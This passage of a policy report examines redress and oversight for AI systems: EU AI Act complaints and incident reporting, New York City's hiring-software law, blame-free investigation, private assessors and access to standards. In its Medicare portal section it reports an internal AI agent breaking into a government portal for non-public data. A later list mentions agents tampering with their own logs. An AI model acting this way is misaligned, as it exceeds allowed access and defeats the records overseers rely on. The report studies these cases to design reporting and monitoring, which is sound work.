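|---|---|---|---|---|---|
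| Market surveillance authority | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes | Correction or withdrawal of the system | The state | None in Article 85 |
| Data protection authority | Misuse of personal data | Yes | Changes in how a company uses the data | The state | A court |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | A financial firm's treatment of a customer | Yes | Compensation up to a limit | Financial firms | A court, if the customer rejects the decision |
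| Certified dispute body | A platform's moderation decision | No | Nothing binding | Platforms | A court |
| Assessor | Its own certification work | Only from its client | Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate | Certified companies | The accreditation body |

Marta can still sue the employer for sex discrimination. A court could award compensation, but she would need money, time and some evidence that the software treats women worse.

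### Harm that people can't see

All of these routes depend on Marta knowing that software was involved. Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. But this duty doesn't apply if the software is exempt from the high-risk rules, either because the developer has claimed an exception or because the same version was already on sale before December 2027. Private employers don't have to register their use of the software in the EU database, so Marta couldn't look it up there. New York City, which has its own law on hiring software, has received very few complaints under it.

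Knowing about the software is also not enough to reveal bias. Suppose Marta finds 20 qualified men and 20 qualified women who applied, and the software shortlisted 12 of the men and eight of the women. If the software treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. If she found 100 of each, and the software had shortlisted 60 of the men and 42 of the women, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time.

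To get these figures, a complaint body needs the employer's records for all applicants, because the people the software shortlisted have no reason to complain. A hundred letters from rejected women contain no information about how the software treats men. A few complaints should be enough for the body to demand the records.

Organisations can do some of this work for individuals. A trade union could send an employer pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex, and compare the results. It could then complain under Article 85 without first identifying a victim. Experience under the Digital Services Act shows that organisations will use such a right. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes from them, and attributes its busiest month, March 2026, to strong engagement from user groups. About 39% of its eligible disputes were requests for a platform to remove content.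 Such content often harms a whole group, not only the person who reports it.

Group complaints are possible under other EU laws too. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people ask a qualified non-profit organisation to complain for them, and member states may let such organisations act without anyone's instruction. The AI Act amended the EU directive on representative actions, under which approved organisations can sue on behalf of consumers. The directive may not help Marta, because a job applicant is not obviously a consumer.

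Article 2(11), in the text compiled by Osborne Clarke, allows member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. A country could use this to give trade unions access to hiring statistics, though it would be wise to state that the rules also cover applicants.

### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

A single complaint body for AI would spare people from working out which regulator to approach. In 2021 the European Economic and Social Committee asked for a complaint or redress mechanism but did not specify what kind of body should run it. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested that the UK government explore an AI ombudsman.

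Such a body could employ people who know how to examine a model, which few small regulators can afford to do. It could also spot a fault that appears in several sectors. Today, if employers, landlords and lenders all used software built on the same flawed model, their customers and applicants would complain to different organizations, and each might see only a few cases.

The main objection to an AI ombudsman is that existing bodies are enough. Recital 170 of the AI Act says roughly this about existing legal remedies. The Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, can already hear complaints about loans that software refused. Judging whether a lender acted fairly depends mostly on knowing how lending should work. An AI ombudsman would have to learn the rules of lending, hiring, housing and welfare benefits, and would duplicate bodies that already know them. The Act also gives equality bodies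 and other authorities that protect fundamental rights a way to obtain developers' documentation.

An AI ombudsman could hear a case only if AI had played a part in the decision, and complainants often can't find out whether it did. An employer could begin by arguing that a recruiter had made the decision. A body that covers all hiring decisions avoids this argument.

However, the objection depends on every sector having a suitable body, and Marta's case suggests that hiring doesn't have one. Borrowers in Britain have a free ombudsman that can order compensation, but rejected applicants mostly have to go to a court or tribunal. Filling such gaps sector by sector would be better than creating one ombudsman for all AI. The sector bodies could share a website that forwards each complaint to the right place and a team of technical specialists, who would then see complaints from every sector.

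The cost of hearing complaints about hiring software seems manageable. The Financial Ombudsman Service spends £1,174 on each case, so at that rate 10,000 complaints a year would cost about £11.7 million. A levy on the companies that sell and use the software could pay for this, as long as those companies had no say in who heard the complaints.

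## What happens after a complaint or an incident

Even if Marta wins compensation, the software will keep ranking other applicants the same way until somebody makes its developer fix it. Forcing a fix requires an authority that notices the problem, establishes the cause and orders a correction.

### From complaint to recall

Suppose Marta complains to the Irish market surveillance authority once the high-risk rules apply. Under the AI Act, the case could go through five steps:

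1. **Intake:** The authority records the complaint and checks that it concerns a system and a law it supervises.
2. **Triage:** It decides which complaints to pursue. Article 79 obliges it to evaluate a system once it has sufficient reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
3. **Investigation:** It checks the software against all the Act's requirements, and the developer must cooperate.
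4. **Order:** If the software falls short, the authority tells the developer to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The developer must do this wherever in the EU it has sold the software.
5. **Direct action:** If the developer misses the deadline, the authority can ban, withdraw or recall the software itself. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

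Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also covers products customers already have. Recalling a kettle depends on owners hearing about the fault, but a developer can often disable online software within minutes. Disabling it immediately isn't always the safest choice, because a hospital that uses the software to prioritise emergency patients may need a replacement first.

The football stadium's face recognition system, unlike Marta's software, has an EU certificate, so the authority would also inform the notified body. Under Article 44, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The provider can appeal.

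Article 82 also lets the authority act against a system that meets every requirement but still poses a risk. However, none of these steps reopens the applications the software has already rejected.

Sometimes most complaints go no further than triage. New Yorkers made more than 400,000 complaints a year about unwanted sales calls in 2016 and 2017, but the responsible state agency referred only two for enforcement, CBS News reported.

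### Incidents that developers must report

As well as allowing complaints, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened (Article 73). A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

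An AI system's link to the harm can be indirect. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a guide from a compliance company, gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on an AI system's incorrect analysis. If the system is a medical device, though, the reporting rules in the device regulations would cover most such cases.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. There are also final deadlines, which run from when it becomes aware of the incident:

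- two days for critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement affecting people in several countries
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for anything else

The developer can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This matters because developers will often want to install a fix right away, which could destroy the evidence unless they keep a copy of the faulty version. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

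Even once the high-risk rules apply, these deadlines will do little about harm that nobody has noticed. If Marta's software breaches equality law, that could count as a serious incident, but a developer that never compares results for men and women may never notice. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, so an authority should check whether that monitoring could have detected the bias.

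### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried relying on complaints about hiring software. Since July 2023, under the city's Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the first two years of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received two complaints, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's blog post. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and only three reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline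 told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

Even if three-quarters of complaints went astray, the two received would imply only about eight in total, so bad routing can't be the whole explanation. The same department, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, received 2,494 complaints under other worker-protection laws in 2025, according to its *Worker Protection Metrics*. Freelancers made 829 of them, mostly about payment, which they can check for themselves, whereas a rejected applicant doesn't know whether an employer has commissioned a bias audit.

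The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They concerned issues such as audit quality and auditor independence. Nobody has confirmed all 17, but these companies may well comply better than most, since they had at least published an audit.

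Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had told the city council six months earlier that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department could have asked the city's technology office for help, but the Comptroller found that it rarely did.

### Employers that decide they are exempt

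The law also has faults that better enforcement alone would not fix. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required disclosures from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the rest of the employers were breaking the law, not using such tools, or using them in a way the law doesn't cover. The researchers call this "null compliance".

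The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that weights the software's score at 49% and a recruiter's opinion at 51% needs no audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and they don't have to tell anyone. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that drafts of the law covered most such tools until a late stage.

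Providers that claim an exemption from the AI Act's high-risk rules must still register the system, and Article 80 lets an authority overrule them. New York could at least require employers to file a short statement when they use a hiring tool they consider exempt.

The notice requirement is a further weakness. An employer that illegally fails to notify candidates also keeps them from learning that they have grounds to complain, so complaints about these employers are the least likely.

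Even a proper audit can miss bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and even different employers. The law's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In this invented example, the software favours men for one job and women for the other:

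| Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Nurse | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

The merged figure looks perfect, although the tool disadvantages one sex in each job. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

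The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing limited resources, it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. That may have changed since. By November 2026 the department had more money and staff, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. The Comptroller's findings are therefore good evidence about an agency that waits for complaints, but not about how the department works now.

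### A public database of harm

A complaint is more useful if other people can see it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) used to forward reports of dangerous products to manufacturers without publishing them in searchable form. In 2011 it opened SaferProducts.gov, a public database where consumers can report a product that has hurt someone or might.

The CPSC sends each report to the manufacturer, if possible within five business days, and normally publishes it ten business days later. The manufacturer can add a comment, or claim that the report is materially inaccurate or contains confidential information. It can't keep a report out of the database just because it disagrees with it.

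Consumers have used the database a good deal. By June 2018 it held 11,334 reports on the ten most-reported types of appliance alone, according to an analysis by the Consumer Federation of America (2018), an advocacy group. Across all products, 30% of reports described an injury and the rest only a risk of one, so complaints can give some warning before anyone gets hurt. An earlier analysis by the Consumer Federation of America (2016) found that fewer than half of the published reports had a manufacturer's comment, although manufacturers can also comment privately.

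It is much less clear how many recalls the database has caused. Each report has a field for linking it to a recall, but the CPSC doesn't always fill it in. The Consumer Federation of America also found that the number of published reports was falling every year, and asked the CPSC to find out why. Products might have become safer, or people might have become less likely to report problems. Companies must also report certain dangerous defects to the CPSC.

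A similar database for AI would need a way to identify the product. A kettle has a brand and model number on its base, but Marta never saw the software that rejected her. From October 2027, Connecticut's SB 5 will require the notice to applicants to include the tool's trade name, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. Fifty applicants rejected by 50 employers could then discover that they were complaining about the same product.

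### The Medicare portal

Sometimes the only people who can report an incident work for the developer. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails released in parliament:

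| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

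OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. But the portal remained vulnerable for almost three months, during which an attacker could have found the same weakness. Patients could not have complained because nothing was visible to them.

A deadline like the EU's, 15 days after a company becomes aware of an incident, would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it did. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the incident. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, so a reporting duty should come with a duty to monitor agents as they work.

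The EU's rules might not have covered this breach, because Article 73 applies to high-risk systems on the market and this was an internal agent. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But an agent that read program files and left patient records alone may not have caused any harm the Act counts as serious. A better rule would include unauthorised access by an internal system, even if the access did no lasting damage.

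Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator that could heavily penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents to the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also needs a staffed contact point that developers know about, since its agency took a day and a half to notice the email.

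### Investigating without blame

Investigators look for the causes of an aircraft accident to prevent another one. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes this their sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this work separately from the FAA. The board publishes its findings and makes recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or ground a plane. The government must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it. Courts can't admit the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

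The reasoning is that a mechanic who expects punishment will keep quiet about a fault that other planes may also have. Police and courts can still pursue wrongdoing, but they have to build their own case.

An AI counterpart would need several things that aviation already has:

- **A trigger:** Developers and users would have to report near misses as well as serious harm.
- **A flight recorder:** The developer would have to preserve the exact model, its instructions and a log of its actions. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with their own records, so the log should be somewhere the agent can't alter it.
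- **Access by right:** Unlike METR at OpenAI, a public investigator should not need the company's permission, and it should choose its own questions.
- **Protected testimony:** Engineers should be able to admit mistakes to the investigator without handing evidence to a prosecutor.
- **Skilled staff:** The Australian Computer Society has asked the government to set capability requirements for people who investigate serious AI incidents.

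A proposal in Australia could conflict with the no-blame approach. A government review recommended considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The threat of prosecution would encourage companies to be careful, but also to describe incidents as vaguely as possible. The best compromise is probably to punish late or false reports severely, treat prompt and honest ones leniently, and keep the investigators separate from the prosecutors. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident under the rules for general-purpose models is not an admission of wrongdoing.

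### Complaints, inspections and incident reports

An authority may receive few complaints even when many people are harmed. Suppose biased software denies 1,000 women an interview. If one in five learns that the employer used software, one in ten of those complains, and a quarter of the complaints reach the right office, as in the Comptroller's test calls, the authority hears from five women. The first two fractions are invented, but the real ones could easily be lower.

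Inspections can find violations that victims haven't noticed. If 10% of employers break a rule, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time. Random inspections also let an authority estimate how common violations are, which it can't do from complaints. But inspectors have to recognise a violation when they see one. If they caught only one in 17, which is roughly what the city caught compared with the Comptroller's count, the chance of finding any would drop to 16%.

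| Source | What it is good at finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Visible harm, including kinds that nobody expected | Harm that victims can't see or connect to AI |
| Inspections | Missing audits, poor records and bias in large datasets | Rare failures, and anything the inspectors don't know to look for |
| Mandatory incident reports | Failures that only the developer can see | Failures that the developer overlooks or hides |

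Inspections should be the main check on hiring software, because inspectors can measure bias from an employer's records. Incident reports matter more for agents like the one that broke into the Medicare portal, since an inspector would have had to look through billions of runs to find the break-in. Complaints work best for obvious failures, such as a refund agent sending a customer someone else's details.

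An authority can also use each source to check the others. If a complaint or an inspection reveals a serious incident that the developer knew about and didn't report, the authority has also found a breach of the reporting duty. It should therefore reserve some inspections for developers that have many users but have never reported an incident.

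## Whether private assessors should hold this power

A notified body can keep a face recognition system off the EU market by refusing it a certificate, and the experts who write a harmonised standard help decide how assessors will judge that system. Neither the assessors nor the experts are elected, and much of their work is confidential.

How much this matters depends on what the private body does. It needs little authority to measure how often software makes mistakes. It needs much more to set the highest acceptable error rate, refuse permission to sell or impose fines, because those decisions bind people who never agreed to them.

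### Delegation in the EU

The EU's main rule on delegation, the Meroni doctrine, comes from a 1958 Court of Justice judgment. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to even out scrap prices. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. Under the doctrine, an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if their use is open to strict review. It may not delegate wide discretion over policy, because the treaties gave that responsibility to the institution itself.

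The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling (bets that a price will fall) in emergencies. The legislation set precise conditions, and courts could review the bans. But that regulator is a public agency, so the case offers limited support for giving similar powers to a private company.

The doctrine is hard to apply to harmonised standards. The Commission requests them, checks them and decides whether to cite them, and no provider has to use them. However, *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) argues that the presumption of conformity is such a strong incentive to use the standards that they may be binding in practice. If so, the drafters have a good deal of policy discretion in deciding what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" means, unless the Commission examines their choices closely before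 it cites the standard.

Notified bodies get their powers from member states, so the doctrine applies to them indirectly at most. Other EU law can still constrain a private certifier. In the 2012 case Fra.bo, the Court applied the rules on free movement of goods to a private German body because a maker of copper pipe fittings could hardly sell in Germany without the body's certificate.

### Delegation in the United States

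American courts have a rule specifically about private bodies, the private nondelegation doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest producers and the miners could negotiate wages and hours that bound smaller producers. In 1940 it upheld a revised law, under which boards of producers only proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

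The Court applied the same test in 2025 to a private company that helps run a telecommunications fund. The company estimates the fund's costs, but a federal agency sets what carriers pay. The challengers objected that the agency approved whatever the company sent. The Court considered it enough that nothing took effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

A dispute about horseracing now tests how far the doctrine reaches. In 2020 Congress let a private corporation write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could check only whether the rules were consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, it replied that it had no power to question the corporation's choice. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this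 arrangement unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress then gave the FTC power to repeal, add to or change the rules.

The Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), decided on 11 June, accepts the amended rule-making but strikes down the enforcement powers. The corporation could investigate, search, fine and seek court orders without the FTC's permission. The FTC could reverse penalties later, but they normally took effect at once, and a company under investigation might settle before any review.

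The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, had reached the opposite conclusion six months earlier. It held that the corporation was subordinate to the FTC because it lacked the final say over rules and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The judges also noted that the FTC could write a rule requiring the corporation to ask permission before acting. Both sides have appealed, and their petitions were pending at the Supreme Court in September 2026.

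The Fifth Circuit treated the corporation as private, so its directors did not need the appointment process that the Constitution requires for federal officers. Berry (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues instead in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that directors who hold government power must be appointed in the same way as any federal officer.

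Most American proposals for AI assessors should pass these tests. An independent verification organization (IVO) in California has no power over a developer. In Illinois, the auditor reports and the Attorney General decides whether to sue. The draft Great American AI Act also leaves penalties to officials. A federal law that copied the EU's notified bodies would be legally riskier, because their refusals to certify take effect without an official's approval. A regulatory market in which private regulators wrote and enforced binding rules would be riskier still. State laws face different limits, because the separation-of-powers part of the doctrine concerns federal power and each state has its own constitution.

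Four design features make delegation safer in both systems:

| Feature | What it requires | A weakness in existing designs |
|---|---|---|
| State criteria | A public body sets the standard that the assessor applies | SB 813 lets applicants propose their own benchmarks |
| Approval | Rules and penalties bind nobody until an official agrees | The official may approve everything |
| Review | An official can examine the evidence and change the result | Review may come after the damage |
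| Appeal | An independent person reconsiders the decision quickly | Certification schemes usually offer this only to the company |

Good practice requires more oversight of private assessors than the Constitution does. The Supreme Court accepts an agency that always agrees with its private partner, but such an agency would not have caught the problem with Boeing's flight-control software. Officials should redo a sample of the assessors' work. People harmed by a system should also be able to appeal against a decision to pass it, since the developer has no reason to appeal.

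### Who can read the rules

If a private committee's text determines whether a product is lawful, people need to be able to read it. The Court of Justice took the first step towards public access in James Elliott (C-613/14), an Irish dispute about crushed stone that had swelled under a building's floors. An Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such stone, and in 2016 the Court said it could. A private body had written the standard, but it did so under the Commission's supervision and to implement a directive, so the standard formed part of EU law.

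The second case began when two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, and the EU's General Court agreed. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision (C-588/21 P). *Malamud/Right to Know CJEU Judgment*, published by the trade association CECE, describes the ruling as the first to find an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

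Immediately after the judgment, the winners' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", while the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC insisted that copyright still protected the texts (Euronews, 2024). According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the judgment did not settle whether the EU must publish the standards in full or only release them on request, or whether they remain under copyright.

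So far the practical change is modest. CEN and CENELEC had 24,982 European standards in early 2026, of which 3,614 were harmonised, according to KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*. The German standards body DIN offered 446 of the harmonised standards free, or about 12%, and it interprets "access" as permission to read them online. The Commission reads the judgment more broadly, as requiring free access to every harmonised standard, including those based on international ones, according to Sweden's National Board of Trade, Kommerskollegium. The Commission has also funded a website where anyone could read the standards without downloading them, but it is still in development, according to the consultancy Mesopartner.

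A later ruling, C-155/24, has not ended the argument. According to Zacek-Gebel (2026), CEN and CENELEC see no immediate duty to publish the standards from that case in the EU's Official Journal, and think requests under the existing law on access to documents are enough.

Standards bodies pay for meetings and quality checks partly by selling standards, and harmonised standards sell well. If everyone could read these free, the bodies would need to replace the lost income. Public money would be the fairest source, since the EU uses these texts to fill in its own laws.

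For AI, the right of access should already cover EN 18286, the quality management standard cited in October 2026. It helps less with drafts, which matter most to anyone who wants to influence a standard. The public doesn't have permanent access to CEN's drafts, though CEN says the Commission and the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association do.

### Who writes them

Even a free standard may favour the people who wrote it. Europe's AI standards committee, JTC 21, draws on more than 1,000 experts in five working groups, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them work for AI developers, universities or consumer groups. The committee should publish that breakdown with each draft.

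*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports concern that the standards may favour large companies over citizens and small firms. The committee can also adopt standards directly from ISO and IEC, which have worked on AI since 2018. If a European trade union joins the discussion at that point, an international committee may already have settled the main questions. Micklitz and Sartor doubt that the EU can do much to adapt such standards to European values.

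Taking part costs far more in staff time than in documents. If all seven standards in the earlier table cost what DIN charges for the draft on risk management, a set would cost about €1,200. If following one working group takes a day a week, including the reading, following all five would occupy one employee full time. That is a tenth of the staff of a ten-person digital rights group, but a trivial share of a large software company's.

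The EU pays some organisations to represent the public in standardisation, including ANEC for consumers and ETUC for workers. They can comment on drafts and attend meetings, but the national standards bodies cast the votes.

Civil society groups tend to think officials would do better than private bodies, but Micklitz and Sartor call that assumption "highly debatable". Industry holds most of the expertise in AI, and the common specifications the Commission has written in other fields have stayed fairly general and needed further detail from the people who work on standards. Micklitz and Sartor see no alternative to sharing the work with industry, though they also consider wider participation badly needed. Their argument is persuasive for test methods, which take specialist knowledge to write, but weaker for choices about how much risk or inequality people should accept, because AI engineers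 have no special expertise in those.

### Two fair results that conflict

Hiring software shows why such choices are not technical. The product scheme in the earlier example compares qualified women with qualified men, while New York City's impact ratio compares all female applicants with all male applicants. A scheme could require a ratio of at least 0.8 on both measures.

In this invented case, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. Fifty of the men are qualified and 30 of the women are, perhaps because the job requires a licence that fewer women hold. The developer can offer three versions of its software:

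| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men shortlisted | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Women shortlisted | 24 | 24 | 32 |
| Ratio for all applicants | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qualified men shortlisted | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Qualified women shortlisted | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unqualified people shortlisted | 0 | 0 | 8 women |

Version A gives qualified men and women the same chance of being shortlisted but fails the city's measure. Version B passes the city's measure by rejecting ten more qualified men, but it fails the other measure because qualified men then have only 75% of the chance that qualified women have. Version C passes both measures, but a quarter of the women on its shortlist are unqualified, and it leaves out ten qualified men and six qualified women.

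Better engineering cannot remove the conflict. If the software shortlists only qualified people, the ratio for all applicants is:

(30 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) × (rate for qualified women ÷ rate for qualified men) = 0.6 × r

To reach 0.8, r must be at least 1.33. But r can be at most 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 under the other measure, so no such software can pass both.

Choosing between the versions means deciding what the employer owes to whom. If the licence is essential, as it is for a pilot, version A looks fair. If the employer could easily train people after hiring them, the requirement itself may be the problem, and qualified applicants are the wrong group to compare. Courts consider a similar question under EU discrimination law, which has no general numerical threshold. They decide whether a practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether it is an appropriate and necessary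 means to a legitimate aim. The answer can differ between two employers that use the same software.

A standard also can't simply fill gaps that legislators left. *It's complicated* (2025), an article on fairness and discrimination under the AI Act, gives the example of a law that requires testing a system's input data but not its results. Standards could not necessarily add a requirement to test the results, though they might sometimes do so.

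Engineers can still specify how to calculate each measure, show which ones conflict and estimate the harm each choice would do to applicants. A public authority should then choose the measure and the minimum for each use, after hearing from employers and job applicants. A laboratory's certificate would report the result without implying that the laboratory had found the software lawful.

### Certificates that discourage scrutiny

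A certificate can do harm if people stop checking for themselves. Suppose 10 of 100 hiring systems on the market are poor, and employers' own trials would catch five of them. If employers rely on a certificate instead, the outcome depends on the assessor:

- If it catches seven of the ten, three poor systems remain in use, which is an improvement.
- If it catches only four, six remain, which is worse than having no certificates.

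Certification therefore has to be better than the checking it replaces, which can include checking by people other than buyers. A journalist may drop a story about a certified product, and an authority with few inspectors may inspect other products first.

Official approval of the assessor adds to this. The Business Software Alliance warned that designation by California would make organisations more credible to "customers, courts, and the public", even though their methods and experience vary widely. The group was lobbying against the bill, but its concern is sound. The official notice that designation is not an endorsement will reach far fewer people than an assessor's advertising.

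These problems are not a reason to abandon assessment, since an unchecked product can also look trustworthy. A scheme can limit the damage by stating on the certificate what the assessor did not test, and by ensuring that the certificate cannot block a lawsuit. Each assessor should also publish how many applicants it has failed, so that buyers can see if it has passed, for example, all of its last 200.

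### What to publish

People can judge an assessor's work only if they can see it, but much of it involves secrets. The AI Act requires authorities and notified bodies to protect the confidential information they receive, including trade secrets and source code. In Illinois, the developer redacts its own audit report, and in California, a registered auditor has to give the report only to its client.

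Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A report might explain how to get past a safeguard, help someone steal a model, or include personal data. If laboratories published their test questions, developers could train on them. A company that expects everything to become public may also show a voluntary assessor as little as it can.

These reasons cover less than companies often claim. The finding that software shortlists fewer qualified women than qualified men reveals nothing about how the software works. It could embarrass the developer and cost it customers, but that isn't what trade secret law is for. Reports could be divided like this:

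| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Scope, test method, number of trials, error rates for each group, untested areas | Everyone |
| A security flaw | The authority at once; everyone after the repair |
| Secret test questions, source code, staff interviews | The authority |
| Personal data | The authority, only where it needs them |

Europe already does something similar with medical devices. For implants and other devices in the highest risk class, the manufacturer must write a public summary of safety and performance, and a notified body must validate it. The notified body's full file stays confidential.

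Someone other than the developer should decide what to remove from the report. The assessor knows the material best, but it may want to stay on good terms with the developer, as METR did with OpenAI. The authority that holds the full report should therefore make the final decision under a short deadline, and the developer should have the right to go to court before publication.

### Private firms or a state agency

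The strongest argument for private assessors is that governments don't have enough people who can do the work. The EU unit that evaluates AI models is much smaller than the notified bodies for medical devices. A private firm can pay market salaries and open a laboratory without waiting for a budget vote. It can also work in several countries, so a developer needs only one set of tests for all of them. And a firm that doesn't report to a minister may find it easier to fail software that the minister's police force wants to buy.

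One argument for a state agency is accountability. Its head answers to elected politicians, courts can review its decisions, and citizens can request its documents. It can also demand evidence by law, and it doesn't lose business when it refuses an application. Governments can do this kind of work, as the FDA does in the United States, where its staff review applications for new drugs. Fees from drug companies partly fund the reviews, but a company that dislikes its reviewer can't hire another.

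Government agencies have failed too, as New York City did with its hiring law and the FAA did with Boeing. Also, if there is only one agency and it misunderstands a new kind of system, developers have nobody else to ask.

Private assessors and public authorities can share the work, as private laboratories and NIST do for encryption products. That arrangement has led to long queues, so it would work better for a small number of dangerous uses than for every hiring tool. For those uses, private laboratories could test the system while a public authority set the threshold, made the decision and published its reasons. Europe could sensibly begin with police face recognition, because the AI Act already requires a public authority to act as the notified body when such a system needs one.
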